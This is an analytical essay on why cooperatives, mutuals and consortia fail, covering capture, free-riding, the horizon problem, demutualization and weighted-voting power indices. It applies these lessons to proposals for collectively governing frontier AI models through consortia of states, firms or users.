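# How cooperatives fail, and what that predicts for collectively governed AI models

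## Cooperatives, consortia and the AI models that would be run like them

A cooperative is an organization that its users, workers or suppliers own and control. Members usually have one vote each, and they share the surplus in proportion to their use of the cooperative. Farmers sell grain and oranges through cooperatives, and households in the American West buy electricity from them. Until the mid-nineteenth century, Americans could buy whole-life insurance only from companies owned by their policyholders.

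Some writers on AI now propose putting the most capable models under the control of cooperatives or consortia. Such a model would be *collectively governed*, meaning that a group of states, firms, users or contributors would own it or have the final say over it, with no single firm or government in charge. Cooperatives and similar organizations are the closest precedent for these proposals, and many of them have failed.

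### Control and surplus

Hansmann's *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), a survey by a legal scholar at Yale, defines ownership as two rights, to control the firm and to receive its net earnings. Shareholders who do little more than elect directors still count as owners if they are entitled to the profits. The same people usually hold both rights, because someone who runs a firm but has no claim on its earnings has little reason to increase them. Those people are also nearly always *patrons* of the firm, meaning that they sell to it or buy from it. The owners of an ordinary company are the patrons who supply its capital, so Hansmann calls it a capital cooperative.

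A *mutual* is a cooperative whose members are its customers and collectively own its reserves, such as a building society or a mutual insurer. A *consortium* is an organization of firms or states, whose votes are usually weighted by money or use.

| Form | Who controls it | Who receives the surplus | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned firm | Suppliers of capital, one vote per share | The same people, per share | General Motors |
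| Consumer cooperative | Customers, usually one vote each | Customers, according to what they buy | Rural electricity cooperatives |
| Worker cooperative | Workers, usually one vote each | Workers | The Mondragon group in Spain |
| Mutual | Policyholders or depositors | The same customers, partly as common reserves | Mutual life insurers |
| Consortium | Member firms or states | Members | MasterCard under its member banks |
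| Nonprofit | A board with no claim on the earnings | Nobody; the money must go into the service | Oxfam |

The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, the movement's official statement since 1995, prescribes equal votes in primary cooperatives, those at the base of the movement. But Hansmann reports that farm marketing cooperatives commonly give members votes in proportion to the value of the crops they deliver. Under the Alliance's draft revision, the *ICA Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026), members of primary cooperatives "normally" have equal votes, while cooperatives at other levels, or with several classes of member, may choose their own democratic arrangement. The 1995 statement also calls for an *asset lock* on part of any reserves, meaning that members cannot share that part out.

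Hansmann treats governments as consumer cooperatives with a territory. On that view, a consortium of states is a cooperative of cooperatives, and each voting delegate answers to members at home who disagree with each other.

Which patrons should own a given firm? Hansmann's answer is the group *j* for which this sum is smallest:

O(*j*) + C(1, *j*) + C(2, *j*) + … + C(*n*, *j*)

O(*j*) is the cost to group *j* of acting as owner. C(*i*, *j*) is the cost to group *i* of contracting with the firm when group *j* owns it. Contracting costs rise when the firm has a monopoly, when customers are locked into it, or when they cannot check what they are buying. In the early twentieth century, for example, farmers could not judge what was in a bag of fertilizer. Investor-owned manufacturers took advantage of this, so farmers set up their own supply cooperatives.

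Ownership also burdens the owners, who must carry risk, watch managers and agree with one another. Hansmann gives the most weight to the last of these burdens. Crop cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would be safer, evidently because wheat growers want the same things as other wheat growers. He concedes that there is no systematic evidence on how quickly shared ownership breaks down as the number of dissimilar owners rises. Still, the pattern suggests trouble for any body that has to seat states, companies and users together.

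### Four ways to fail

*Capture* is control of a collective body by a few large members, or by its managers, at the expense of the rest. Policyholders formally own America's mutual life insurers, but they are so numerous and scattered that boards that choose their own successors have run most of these companies from the start. Hansmann doubts that this has harmed policyholders very much. He argues that they were protected mainly because no investor stood to gain by gambling with their premiums, and that their own control of the company mattered less. This argument works well for life insurance, but it applies poorly to an AI model if the purpose of collective control is to let many people decide how the model is used, because capture would defeat that purpose.

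*Free-riding* is taking the benefit of a shared good while leaving others to provide it. In a firm with N worker-owners, a member who works harder gets on average 1/N of the extra income, so in a firm of a hundred she gets one pound of every hundred her extra work brings in. In *From Here to There*, an essay on why worker cooperatives are so scarce, Elster finds this problem in nineteenth-century British cooperatives with several plants. They argued over whether to pay the profit bonus plant by plant or at one rate for the whole firm. Under a single rate, a plant whose members worked little could benefit from the harder work of another. Elster adds that the advocates of separate bonuses seem not to have noticed that members can also free-ride on each other within a single plant.

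*Demutualization* is the conversion of a member-owned organization into an investor-owned one. Brokers and dealers long owned the stock exchanges they traded on, because an exchange with most of the business could otherwise have overcharged them. New technology then created rival trading venues, which reduced that danger, and major exchanges converted to investor ownership. On this reading, the members gave up ownership they no longer needed. Calling a conversion a failure therefore requires evidence that it harmed the members or the organization's original purpose.

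*Decision paralysis* is failure to decide, or to decide in time, because too many members must agree. The plate-lock makers of Wolverhampton, a workers' cooperative, had earned between 18 and 32 percent on a costly lock, but demand for it vanished and common locks brought in only about 9 percent. A private manufacturer would probably have dismissed the men he could not profitably employ. The members would have had to dismiss each other, and instead they went on making locks for stock until their resources ran out and the best workers left. The account that Elster quotes blames an unwillingness to make sacrifices, which is not quite an inability to agree, so the case fits the definition imperfectly. It does show how a group can fail because the one decision that might save it would hurt the members who vote on it.

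All four describe how things go wrong, which is separate from where the organization ends up. It may close, convert to another form, or carry on under the same name after losing its purpose. The last of these happened to the Rochdale Co-operative Manufacturing Society, a cotton mill that paid its workers a share of the profits, though Elster notes that it had never been a cooperative in the full sense. Its success attracted investors, the number of shareholders rose from two or three hundred to 1,400, and the newcomers abolished the workers' bonus. The mill was prosperous at the time, so a count of bankruptcies would have missed this failure.

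Studies often combine these outcomes or measure only one of them. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, used social security records to follow Uruguayan firms and counted a firm as failed when it left the register. The records don't include the reason for the exit, so a thriving firm bought by a competitor counts as a failure, while a cooperative that came to depend on hired workers without votes counts as a survivor. Burdín thinks very few firms were bought out, and his result held when he excluded cooperatives with many hired workers, so these misclassifications probably did little to distort it. But the measure doesn't show how many cooperatives kept their purpose.

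The "degeneration thesis" is an old claim that worker cooperatives in a market economy either fail commercially or give up their democracy. These are separate outcomes, and the second needs dividing further. *Worker cooperative 'regeneration'* (Garcia and McLachlan, 2025) follows earlier work in separating organizational degeneration, in which power moves to managers, from goal degeneration, in which growth and profit take priority.

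An AI model can still be used after the body that governs it closes, unlike a lock factory, which stops making locks. The *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, still exist, and whoever holds them can run the model.

### Why anyone would want this

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's recommendations to the companies that train such models, gives the main reasons for governing one collectively. The first is concentration of power. In conversations with leaders of AI companies and civil society groups, the project found growing discomfort about how much power the technology gives to a few individuals. A related worry is access, since an owner can decide who uses the model and who shares in the gains. The third reason is legitimacy. Experts disagree about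 whether fast or cautious development serves the public better, and the project expects people to trust the answer more if the public had a formal part in reaching it.

The remaining reason is safety. Companies with a social mission tend to drift toward financial self-interest, and co-owners who care about other things might hold back a release that investors would push through. This is a hope about how co-owners would vote, but the recommendations themselves include a warning that employees who stand to gain a lot of money cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest.

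Hansmann does not discuss AI, but his account of contracting costs suggests a more mundane argument. A business that builds its products on one company's model ties itself to that supplier and has trouble checking what it is getting. The banks that issued Visa cards were in a similar position while Bank of America owned the brand. They feared that it would exploit them, and their resistance began to limit the system's growth. Bank of America eventually sold Visa to them.

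A sceptic could reply, from the same source, that investor-owned firms won back the fertilizer trade once federal disclosure rules helped farmers verify quality. If regulators can make a model's behaviour and risks visible to outsiders, much of the economic case for shared ownership goes away. The worry about concentrated power remains, because the model still has one owner.

### The candidates

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) contrasts the two usual ways of governing AI, private ownership and state regulation, with stewardship by the communities that produce and depend on the resources. Proposals for frontier models do not fit neatly on either side of that division, and they come in four forms.

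- In a consortium of states, governments jointly fund a laboratory and decide through a common council what it builds and releases.
- In a public-private laboratory, one or more governments and a group of companies divide the costs and the seats on the board.
- In a cooperative of users or workers, the people who use the model or build it elect the board and share any surplus.
- In an open community project, volunteers and institutions build a model under rules of their own and usually publish the weights, as the BigScience workshop did with models it trained on publicly granted supercomputers.

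The open project fits Hansmann's scheme least well. There may be no surplus to assign, and once the weights are public, the contributors cannot regain control of the copies by voting.

Shopkeepers collectively own several of the large American hardware chains, but the outlets of a fast-food chain rarely own it. He suggests this is because a fast-food brand must be ready to expel an outlet that lets its standards slip, and co-owners find it very hard to treat one another unequally. A consortium that had to cut off a member state for misusing a shared model would face the same problem.

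### Two limits on the comparison

A frontier model needs far more capital than most cooperatives have ever raised. Of the worker-managed firms in Burdín's data, 63 percent started with between 6 and 18 workers, and such firms in Uruguay usually finance themselves from bank loans and retained earnings. Lawyers can own their firms partly because a law firm needs little capital, and Hansmann's explanations for investment banks' move to outside investors include their growing need for it. Garrido-Merchán describes the chip clusters that train frontier models as available to only a handful of firms and states.

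The shortage of capital most affects cooperatives of users or workers and community projects. A consortium of states might well find the money, since states can tax. But it would then depend on its largest contributors, who would probably ask for votes in proportion to their funding. This would create a risk that they capture the consortium.

The other limit concerns who is harmed. When the Wolverhampton locksmiths misjudged their market, they and their creditors bore the loss, but a serious mistake with a frontier model could injure people who never joined the collective, used the model or paid for it. The groups 1 to *n* in Hansmann's sum are all patrons of the firm, so the sum leaves out harm to anyone else, and a form of ownership can pass his test of efficiency while leaving outsiders exposed. Limited liability adds to the exposure because owners risk no more than they put in. Hansmann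 remarks in a footnote that the rule is arguably inefficient with respect to accident victims, and that it survives because potential victims cannot organize against it.

The International Cooperative Alliance asks cooperatives to work for the sustainable development of their communities, but through policies that members approve, so the protection of outsiders depends on a vote they have no part in. Good results for members are therefore weak evidence that a collectively governed model would be safe for everybody else. Admitting everyone the model might affect would answer this objection in principle, but those members would have very little in common, and Hansmann found differences among owners to be the most costly problem.

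## Economic theory: why members underinvest, free-ride and sell

Economists usually explain why cooperatives struggle by looking at what individual members gain or lose from a decision. Members who act sensibly in their own interest can still leave their cooperative short of money or vote to end it.

### Free-riding in large groups

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) concerns goods that a group cannot withhold from anyone in it. Such goods "must be available to everyone if they are available to anyone" (Olson, quoted in Iliopoulos and Cook, *The Internal Organization of the Cooperative Firm*, 1999). For example, when a farmers' association bargains for a better crop price, growers who never joined may get that price too.

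Suppose a collective good costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the group. In a group of five equal members, each gets 200 from it, so each would rather pay the full 100 than go without. In a group of fifty, each gets 20, and nobody will pay alone. All fifty would gain if everyone paid 2, but each does better by keeping the 2 while the others pay. Olson therefore expected large groups to provide too little of such goods unless they could compel payment or offer contributors some private benefit.

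The result changes when members benefit unequally. If one of the fifty gets 15 percent of the benefit, worth 150, it buys the good for 100, and the other forty-nine benefit without paying. Olson described this as the small exploiting the great. The large member may well ask for extra votes in return, so a remedy for free-riding can lead to capture.

Paid-up members also free-ride. Royer's survey of the economic literature, *Cooperative Organizational Strategies* (1999), points out that newcomers to a farm cooperative usually get the same payment per unit delivered as the members who financed its plant. Substantial entry fees deal with this, as does a rule that keeps each member's capital in proportion to their use of the cooperative. Free-riding by outsiders is harder to stop. Iliopoulos and Cook note that some groups still provide themselves with collective goods, and that economists have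 since begun to study the conditions under which this happens.

### The horizon problem

The *horizon problem* is that members vote against investments that pay off after they expect to leave. *Property rights and the behavior of the firm in a socialist state* (Furubotn and Pejovich, 1970) analysed it in Yugoslavia's self-managed firms. Workers there had neither permanent nor transferable claims on capital (Furubotn, 1980, *The socialist labor-managed firm and bank-financed investment*). They shared the firm's income only while they worked there. If they took the surplus as wages and saved it, they kept the principal, whereas they could never withdraw money they left in the firm.

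Take a project that costs 100 and returns 20 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the returns are worth

20/1.1 + 20/1.1² + … + 20/1.1¹⁰ ≈ 123

and the cooperative should go ahead. A member who leaves after three years collects only the first three payments, worth about 50, and votes no. The size of the membership makes no difference if everyone bears an equal part of the cost and gets an equal part of the returns. To vote yes, a member must expect to stay at least eight years. Under majority rule the outcome depends on how long the median member expects to stay.

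Pejovich (1992), in *Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed*, gives the general formula. A member who expects to stay *t* years, and who could earn interest at rate *i* elsewhere, needs the firm's investment to return each year at least

*r* = *i*(1 + *i*)^*t* / ((1 + *i*)^*t* − 1)

With interest at 10 percent, the return *r* that a member needs is 110 percent if they leave after one year, 26 percent after five, 16 percent after ten and 13 percent after fifteen. An investor who could sell a share in a lasting asset at any time would accept 10 percent. Recruiting young workers may not lower *r*, because a 45-year-old often stays longer than a younger colleague who hopes to advance by changing employers.

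The horizon problem predicts that members will invest too little of their own money but too much money borrowed on long terms. Pejovich imagines an asset that costs $1,000,000 and yields $118,326 a year for fifteen years, so its present value at 10 percent is only $900,000. An ordinary firm would turn it down. But if the workers finance it with a twenty-year loan, they pay $117,460 a year and keep $866 a year for as long as the asset lasts. Whoever works there afterwards must make the last five years of payments.

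This assumes that a departing member leaves with nothing. Suppose instead that she can sell her membership. After three years the project has seven payments left, worth about 97 to her successor, or 73 at today's value. Added to her own 50, that makes 123, so she votes yes. "New-generation" farm cooperatives work roughly like this. Members buy shares that carry the right to deliver a set amount of crop, and can sell them at a price that reflects expected returns. Cook and Iliopoulos, in *Beginning to Inform the Theory of the Cooperative Firm*, use Dakota Growers Pasta as their example. Royer lists the drawbacks: newcomers need a lot of cash, early investors profit from holding shares rather than from using the cooperative, and some shares became so expensive that retiring farmers could not sell them and leased out their delivery rights instead.

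The other main reply is to keep memberships unsaleable but give each member an account inside the firm. *On some alleged ‘problems’* (2018), a defence of workplace democracy, accepts that the horizon problem was real in Yugoslavia but argues that internal capital accounts solve it. At Mondragon, according to Global Justice Center's *Cooperativization on the Mondragón Model As Alternative to Globalizing Capitalism*, new members pay a fee of about a year's salary to open the account. The cooperative adds profits to it, subtracts losses, and repays the balance when the member leaves. Each member has one vote regardless of the balance.

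If the account returned the full 100 after three years, that would be worth 75 today, and together with the 50 it would be enough to win her vote. The firm must still find the money when she leaves. *Self-financing in Labor-managed Firms (LMFs)* (2007) accepts that such accounts counter the horizon problem, but warns of neglected difficulties in distributing, reinvesting and repaying the surplus. It proposes cooperative bonds, which carry their own risks. In *The Labor-Managed Firm in the Long Run* (2018), the economist Gregory Dow also says that the problem arises only under particular arrangements. The horizon problem is therefore best understood as an objection to one common set of membership rules.

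### Cook's five problems

In 1995 the agricultural economist Michael Cook listed five weaknesses of cooperatives, including the free-rider and horizon problems, and traced them to poorly defined property rights.

| Problem | How it arises | Remedies that cooperatives use |
|---|---|---|
| Free-rider | Newcomers share in assets that others paid for | Entry fees; capital in proportion to use |
| Horizon | Members lose their claim when they leave | Tradable shares or delivery rights |
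| Portfolio | Members must invest where they trade, so they cannot spread their risk | Separate pools of capital for separate activities |
| Control | No share price reveals how well managers are doing | Outside directors; close watch by members |
| Influence costs | Members lobby for decisions that favour them | Fewer kinds of product; outside graders |

The portfolio problem may matter less than theory suggests. In theory, it makes farmers cautious, because a bad year for their crop is often a bad year for the cooperative that processes it. But Hansmann observes that family farms dominate American grain production even though they depend heavily on one or two volatile crops, and he concludes that risk-bearing is probably not a major influence on patterns of ownership.

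The control problem is also disputed. A cooperative cannot reward its managers with share options, and farmers may know little about consumer marketing or finance. But Iliopoulos and Cook cite the view that a small cooperative with one purpose and similar members may control its managers better than an investor-owned firm, because much of the members' income depends on the cooperative.

The term *influence costs* comes from Milgrom and Roberts (1990), who define them as the losses that arise when people inside an organization try to bend its decisions to their private benefit. These losses include the damage done when such people succeed and the cost of restraining them. When a national supply cooperative plans a fertilizer plant, for instance, members lobby to have it near their own farms. In large cooperatives that handle several crops, members have quarrelled so much over grading that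 managers routinely hired an outside company to do it. Royer remarks that Cook gives no argument for expecting higher influence costs in cooperatives than in other firms. Royer's own argument is that shareholders all want more wealth, while farmers' interests vary with what they grow.

Cook made these five problems part of a life-cycle model. Farmers start a cooperative to escape a buyer or supplier who exploits them, and it offers better prices. Competitors respond by improving theirs, so the cooperative's success can remove its reason to exist. Once the price gap has closed, members notice the five problems, which they had tolerated while the cooperative's prices were better. Its leaders must then decide whether to close or convert it, continue with new sources of capital, or turn it into a new-generation cooperative. Royer took the model to mean that cooperatives inevitably dissolve or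 convert. Iliopoulos and Cook rejected that reading and pointed to later work on how traditional cooperatives can repair their rules and continue.

Attempts to measure the damage have been largely inconclusive. Royer describes a study of American milk processors by Porter and Scully, who found cooperatives less efficient than other firms and blamed their property rights. Sexton and Iskow replied that the study measured output by value added, which made cooperatives look less efficient because they bottled milk, a low-margin business, while their rivals made more expensive products.

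### Members who hire non-members

*Coops or co-nots* quotes a passage in which Beatrice and Sidney Webb put forward the degeneration thesis. The economist Avner Ben-Ner gave the thesis a precise economic form in 1984, arguing that a worker cooperative is most likely to stop being a cooperative when it does well.

A hypothetical cooperative has 100 members and a net income of 5,000, so each member takes home 50. The market wage for the same work is 30. One member retires. If the others admit a replacement as a full member, everyone still gets 50. If they hire the replacement at 30, the remaining 99 share 4,970 and get about 50.2 each. The gain is tiny, but it grows each time they do this. With 50 members and 50 employees, each member gets 70, and with 10 members and 90 employees, each gets 230. If the members keep filling vacancies in the way that pays them best, the cooperative becomes a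 small partnership of employers without anyone having to vote to abolish it.

Elster found nineteenth-century cases that fit the theory. A boot and shoe cooperative in Northamptonshire refused membership to some of its workers, who left and founded two new societies. Those societies then began refusing membership to their own employees, who founded more. At the Co-Operative Padlock Society, members declined to elect other workers as shareholders because half of the non-members' bonus went into the reserve fund. American plywood cooperatives also hired many non-members, often for the same jobs as members.

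The standard remedy is to charge new members for admission. The gap of 20 a year between a member's income and the wage has a present value of about 123 over ten years at a 10 percent discount rate. If newcomers pay about that much, existing members lose little or nothing by admitting them. Few workers have that much money, so Mondragon lets them pay the fee from their earnings. A rule that every permanent worker must be offered membership addresses the problem more directly, but the members who would profit from repealing it can usually vote on it.

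### The vote to sell

Members make the same calculation on a larger scale when they decide whether to sell the whole cooperative. Suppose a buyer offers each member 1,000. Membership is worth 60 a year in lower prices or better service, and a typical member expects to enjoy it for ten more years. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that benefit is worth about 463 today, so the member votes to sell.

The same 60 a year would be worth 1,200 if it continued for ever. The sale is therefore a bad bargain if future members count, but they have no vote. A present member would refuse the offer on financial grounds alone only if they expected another 37 years of benefits. Part of the 1,000 may also come from reserves that earlier members built up and left in the cooperative, and the sale then gives those savings to whoever is a member on the day. Elster adds that a buyer does not need everyone's consent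 if the cooperative's shares trade freely and outsiders already hold a substantial minority. Worker-shareholders who hold the pivotal shares can then ask a high price for them.

An asset lock reduces what members receive from a sale. If 800 of the 1,000 comes from locked reserves, the offer falls to 200 and the member votes no. But reserves that no individual can ever claim also discourage members from investing. eXtension's *Property Rights and Patronage* explains that the imperfection in members' property rights is more serious when a cooperative keeps profits as common reserves than when it allocates them to named individuals. Tradable shares solve the horizon problem but make a takeover easier, while locked reserves do the opposite. Mondragon's accounts fall in between, since members can recover their savings but have no seat to sell.

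Loyalty is the remaining defence. In this example, a member would have to value the cooperative's independence at 537 or more to turn the money down. That is possible, since people make comparable sacrifices for causes they believe in. But Iliopoulos and Cook quote the economist Holger Bonus, who thought that a "cooperative spirit" had once held members' opportunism in check but tends to weaken as associations grow.

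Real sales have had other motives too. Collins, whose work Royer summarizes, studied five American farm cooperatives that had restructured and tested whether members wanted to cash in equity worth more than its book value. The evidence for this was mixed. The only explanation that all the evidence supported was that outside investors supplied capital more cheaply than members did.

### Ownership, efficiency and rarity

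Hansmann's rule weighs these problems along with other costs and gives ownership to the group for which the total is lowest. Suppose running a firm together would cost customers 30 and investors only 10. If investors own it, overcharging and lock-in cost the customers 25, for a total of 35. If customers own it, capital costs an extra 15, for a total of 45. Investors should then own the firm, although customers are the more exposed group. If worse lock-in raises the customers' cost from 25 to 40, the total under investor ownership rises to 50, and customers should own the firm.

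Collective decisions are costly because owners spend time informing themselves, arguing and building coalitions, and because they may then decide badly, for instance when a majority overrides a minority that has much more at stake. Hansmann admits that it is unclear which cost matters more. His evidence that the costs are large is indirect, because he infers it from the rarity of firms with many dissimilar owners, taking prevailing patterns of ownership to be roughly efficient. He says this inference holds only where ownership is easy to reassign and law, tax and regulation do not strongly favour one form. He thinks the United States meets these conditions reasonably well.

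Pejovich draws the same inference about worker cooperatives with less caution. He argues that because investors and workers in a free market can sign any contract they like, and worker control has not appeared on a significant scale, it must be worth less to workers than it costs to provide. Elster's essay is largely a reply to this kind of argument, and he gives four ways cooperatives could be rare without being inefficient.

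- People tend to want the kind of firm they see around them, so scarcity can keep demand low.
- Unusual ventures attract unusual people, including excessive risk-takers, and may fail for that reason.
- Competitors and lenders may discriminate. Before the Wolverhampton locksmiths ran out of customers, rival masters had sold at a loss to ruin them, and John Stuart Mill sent £10 to help them hold out.
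- A cooperative that teaches its members to run a business loses the benefit when they take those skills to an ordinary firm.

Any of these could trap an economy in the worse arrangement. Even if everyone would be better off with cooperatives everywhere, the first group of workers to form one might not gain. Elster guesses that discrimination mattered a good deal, but he says nobody can measure it even approximately, and he does not claim to have proved that such a trap occurred. He concludes that the scarcity of cooperatives leaves open how efficient they are.

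That seems right, and the sceptics face another difficulty. Porter and Scully explained the survival of supposedly inefficient dairy cooperatives by favourable taxes, cheap credit and free government services. An economist who explains survival this way can hardly assume that scarcity is the result of a neutral market. Moreover, only some kinds of cooperative are scarce. *Coops or co-nots* cites an estimate that in 2008 more than 120 million Americans belonged to 48,000 cooperatives, of which only about 300 were worker cooperatives. Whatever limits worker cooperatives does not obviously limit those run by farmers, shoppers or electricity customers.

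### When the members are states or firms

These theories concern farmers and workers, and their assumptions carry over unevenly to a consortium that owns an AI model.

The horizon problem is weaker for investment in the model itself, because states and firms do not retire and a frontier model loses its lead within months, so most of the return arrives early. If a model costs 100 and brings in 130 a year later, then becomes obsolete, that return is worth 118 today at a 10 percent discount rate to any member who stays for the year. The problem remains for investments that outlast the model, such as data centres, power supplies and slow research on safety. A government facing an election, or a company planning to leave and build its own model, has the same reason to vote against them as a worker about to leave a cooperative.

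Free-riding is probably worse when the asset is short-lived. Farmers who have paid for a grain elevator can use it for decades, but a consortium must keep financing new models, and each round gives members another chance not to contribute. The consortium can deny access to those who do not pay, unless it publishes the weights or its product is a safety finding that everyone can read. Having few members helps, by Olson's reasoning, but a consortium that relies on one or two rich members to pay for the rest will find it hard to refuse them control.

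Ben-Ner's argument also applies to a collectively governed AI model, with customers in place of employees. Founding states could admit other countries as full members, or sell them access without a vote and divide the proceeds among fewer owners. The founders have a financial incentive to sell access, and it grows as the model becomes more profitable.

Cook's portfolio problem should matter little to a large state, because the state's contribution would be a small part of its budget. It is more serious for a company whose products all run on the shared model. The control problem may be milder than in farming, because members can test their model against its competitors, so they don't need a share price to see that it has fallen behind. Influence costs look at least as high as in farming. A data centre brings jobs and some physical control to the country that hosts it, so members would have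 stronger reasons to fight over the site than farmers have over a fertilizer plant.

The decision to sell changes most when the cooperative owns an AI model. A model that will soon be obsolete benefits its members only briefly, but a buyer will pay little for it for the same reason. The buyer would mainly want the staff, the chips and the ability to train the next model. Member companies might accept such an offer, but member states would also weigh security and prestige, which could discourage them from selling as loyalty does in a farm cooperative. States would also be very unlikely to let a fellow member sell its seat to the highest bidder. That rules out tradable seats, the neatest cure for the horizon problem, and leaves entry fees, capital accounts or binding commitments to pay.

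### Thresholds without frequencies

With the figures used here, a member who expects to stay seven years votes against the investment and one who expects to stay eight votes for it. The calculations don't show how many cooperatives have a majority of short-stayers, or how often a buyer makes the offer of 1,000 that would tempt members to sell. In Ben-Ner's theory, members gain by hiring outsiders, yet when Elster wrote, the Mondragon cooperatives were still close to his ideal of a firm owned equally by all its workers and by nobody else. Life Itself's *A Marxist, an Economist and a Political Scientist walk into a bar* goes further, arguing that evidence from real cooperatives seems to contradict the theorists' pessimism. Whether it does depends on how many cooperatives have started and what share of them have failed, sold out or lost their purpose, which can't be worked out from members'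 incentives alone.

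## Voting theory: when large members take control and when nobody can decide

A cooperative's decisions depend on its members' interests and on how it counts their votes. Some rules let a large member get its way almost every time, and others let hardly anything pass.

### The median member and the outside owner

Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, compared two constitutions for a firm. In one, a group of customers owns the firm and makes decisions by one member, one vote. In the other, an outsider makes the decisions and keeps the profit. Both constitutions set who will decide before anyone knows what decisions the firm will face.

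A majority vote in a cooperative tends to follow the median member, whose preference has equal numbers of members on either side. Suppose five members vote on an improvement that would cost each of them 50, or 250 in total. It is worth 20, 30, 40, 100 and 200 to them, or 390 altogether. The group would gain 140, but the proposal loses by three votes to two because three members, including the median member, value it at less than 50. If all five had valued it at the average of 78, they would all have voted yes.

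An outside owner goes wrong differently, by catering to the customers closest to leaving. Suppose an improvement costs 10 per customer and is worth 30 to most customers, but only 5 to those who might switch to a competitor. If the owner needs to keep the second group and charges everyone the same price, it can raise the price by at most 5, so it doesn't make the improvement.

Hart and Moore found that a cooperative does better than an outside owner when its members all rank the options in the same order, because they then vote unanimously for the best one. Under perfect competition, the outside owner does better. In their earlier paper on stock exchanges, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), they concluded that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed. This fits Hansmann's account of why exchanges converted once rival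 trading venues appeared.

In the five-member example, the two supporters could pay the three opponents to agree. The opponents would lose 60 between them and the supporters would gain 200, so any total payment between those amounts would leave both groups better off. Hart and Moore rule out such deals because members have private information, which would let the opponents exaggerate their losses. Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objects that this leaves out the committees and procedures that exchanges set up partly to help dissimilar members strike bargains.

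In Pirrong's own model, the threat of leaving matters a great deal. If an exchange charged fees and split the profit equally, low-cost brokers would in effect subsidize high-cost ones, so the low-cost brokers prefer an exchange that makes no profit. They can get one if they can credibly threaten to set up their own. An AI consortium member that could train a comparable model alone would have the same kind of leverage, whatever its share of the votes.

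### How votes turn into power

In a consortium with weighted votes, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its influence. The *Banzhaf power index* measures influence by how often a member's vote would change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. Researchers largely forgot that paper, and John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965.

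To compute the index, list every coalition with enough votes to pass a motion. A member is *critical* to a coalition if the others in it would fall short without that member. If η(*i*) is the number of coalitions to which member *i* is critical, the member's share of power is

β(*i*) = η(*i*) / (η(1) + η(2) + … + η(*n*))

Take three members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion that needs 51.

| Winning coalition | Total votes | Critical members |
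|---|---|---|
| 50 and 49 | 99 | Both |
| 50 and 1 | 51 | Both |
| 50, 49 and 1 | 100 | Only the member with 50 |

The largest member is critical three times and the others once each, so the shares of power are 60, 20 and 20 percent. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with 1, because each can form a majority with the largest member but the two cannot form one together. If all three voted by coin toss, the largest would be on the winning side 87.5 percent of the time and each of the others 62.5 percent. A member with no votes would agree with the result half the time by chance.

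Some members with votes have no power. If four members have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes and a simple majority wins, any two of the first three can pass a motion and the fourth never makes a difference. Luxembourg was in this position from 1958 to 1972 in the Council of what is now the European Union, according to *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025). *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) describes Banzhaf's remedy, which was to choose the weights so that each representative's chance of deciding a vote is proportional to the size of the constituency.

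A large member can dominate with far less than half the votes if the rest are spread among many small members. Suppose one member has 20 percent and a hundred others share the remainder equally. If the hundred vote at random, about fifty of them usually approve. The large member decides the result whenever 38 to 62 of them approve, which happens in about 99 percent of votes. Petróczy calculates that such a member's share of power rises from 48 percent with fifty small members to 98 percent with two hundred.

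### If members don't toss coins

The last result depends heavily on the small members voting randomly and independently. This assumption is built into the index, which counts every coalition equally. If the small members always voted together, their 80 percent would win every time and the large member would have no power.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the assumption of random voting against American and European elections and rejected it. If people voted at random, the chance that one vote decides an election among *n* voters would be proportional to 1/√*n*, but in the data it was roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Close results in large electorates were rarer than random voting would produce. Their evidence comes from popular elections, but governments and companies on a council don't vote at random either, since many have lasting allies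 and rivals.

It is also hard to guess from the voting weights which members will form alliances. Felsenthal and Machover describe how Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that the large states would combine against the small ones in Congress. Party, region and economic interest turned out to matter much more than size.

Other indices also give different answers. *The power of the largest player* (2018) considers four property owners with 50, 26, 15 and 9 percent of the votes who decide by two-thirds majority. The largest has 50 percent of the power by Banzhaf's measure and 58 percent by the Shapley–Shubik index, which averages over every order in which members might join a coalition. A third measure gives that owner all of the power. For a member with 20 percent of the votes among two hundred small members, the Shapley–Shubik figure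 is about 25 percent, compared with 98 percent by Banzhaf's measure. Petróczy cites research suggesting that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in real bodies of this kind. The true figure is probably above 25 percent, but nobody should take the 98 percent literally. The indices are more useful for finding members with no influence, or with a veto, than for measuring how much influence the others have.

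### When everyone must agree

A unanimity rule protects every member from being outvoted, but it also lets each member block any proposal. If each member approves a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all *n* approve with probability 0.9^*n*. A body of seven passes about 48 percent of proposals, and a body of twenty-seven, the size of the European Union, passes about 6 percent. If the larger body could pass proposals despite one or two objections, it would also pass about 48 percent.

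The assumption that members vote independently matters here too. Every member in the following table approves 90 percent of proposals, and the rows differ only in how much the members' objections overlap.

| How members' objections are related | Seven members pass | Twenty-seven members pass |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone objects to the same proposals | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone approves half of the proposals; on the other half, each approves with probability 0.8 | 60% | 50% |
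| Objections are independent | 48% | 6% |
| Objections overlap as little as possible | 30% | 0% |

The second row is probably the most realistic. The larger body passes half of its proposals overall, including all the easy ones but only about one in 400 of the contested ones. Voting records can hide this problem completely, because members seldom put forward a proposal they expect to lose. The International Monetary Fund's Executive Board rarely votes and tries to reach consensus, according to *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), an informal research note for the organization Forethought.

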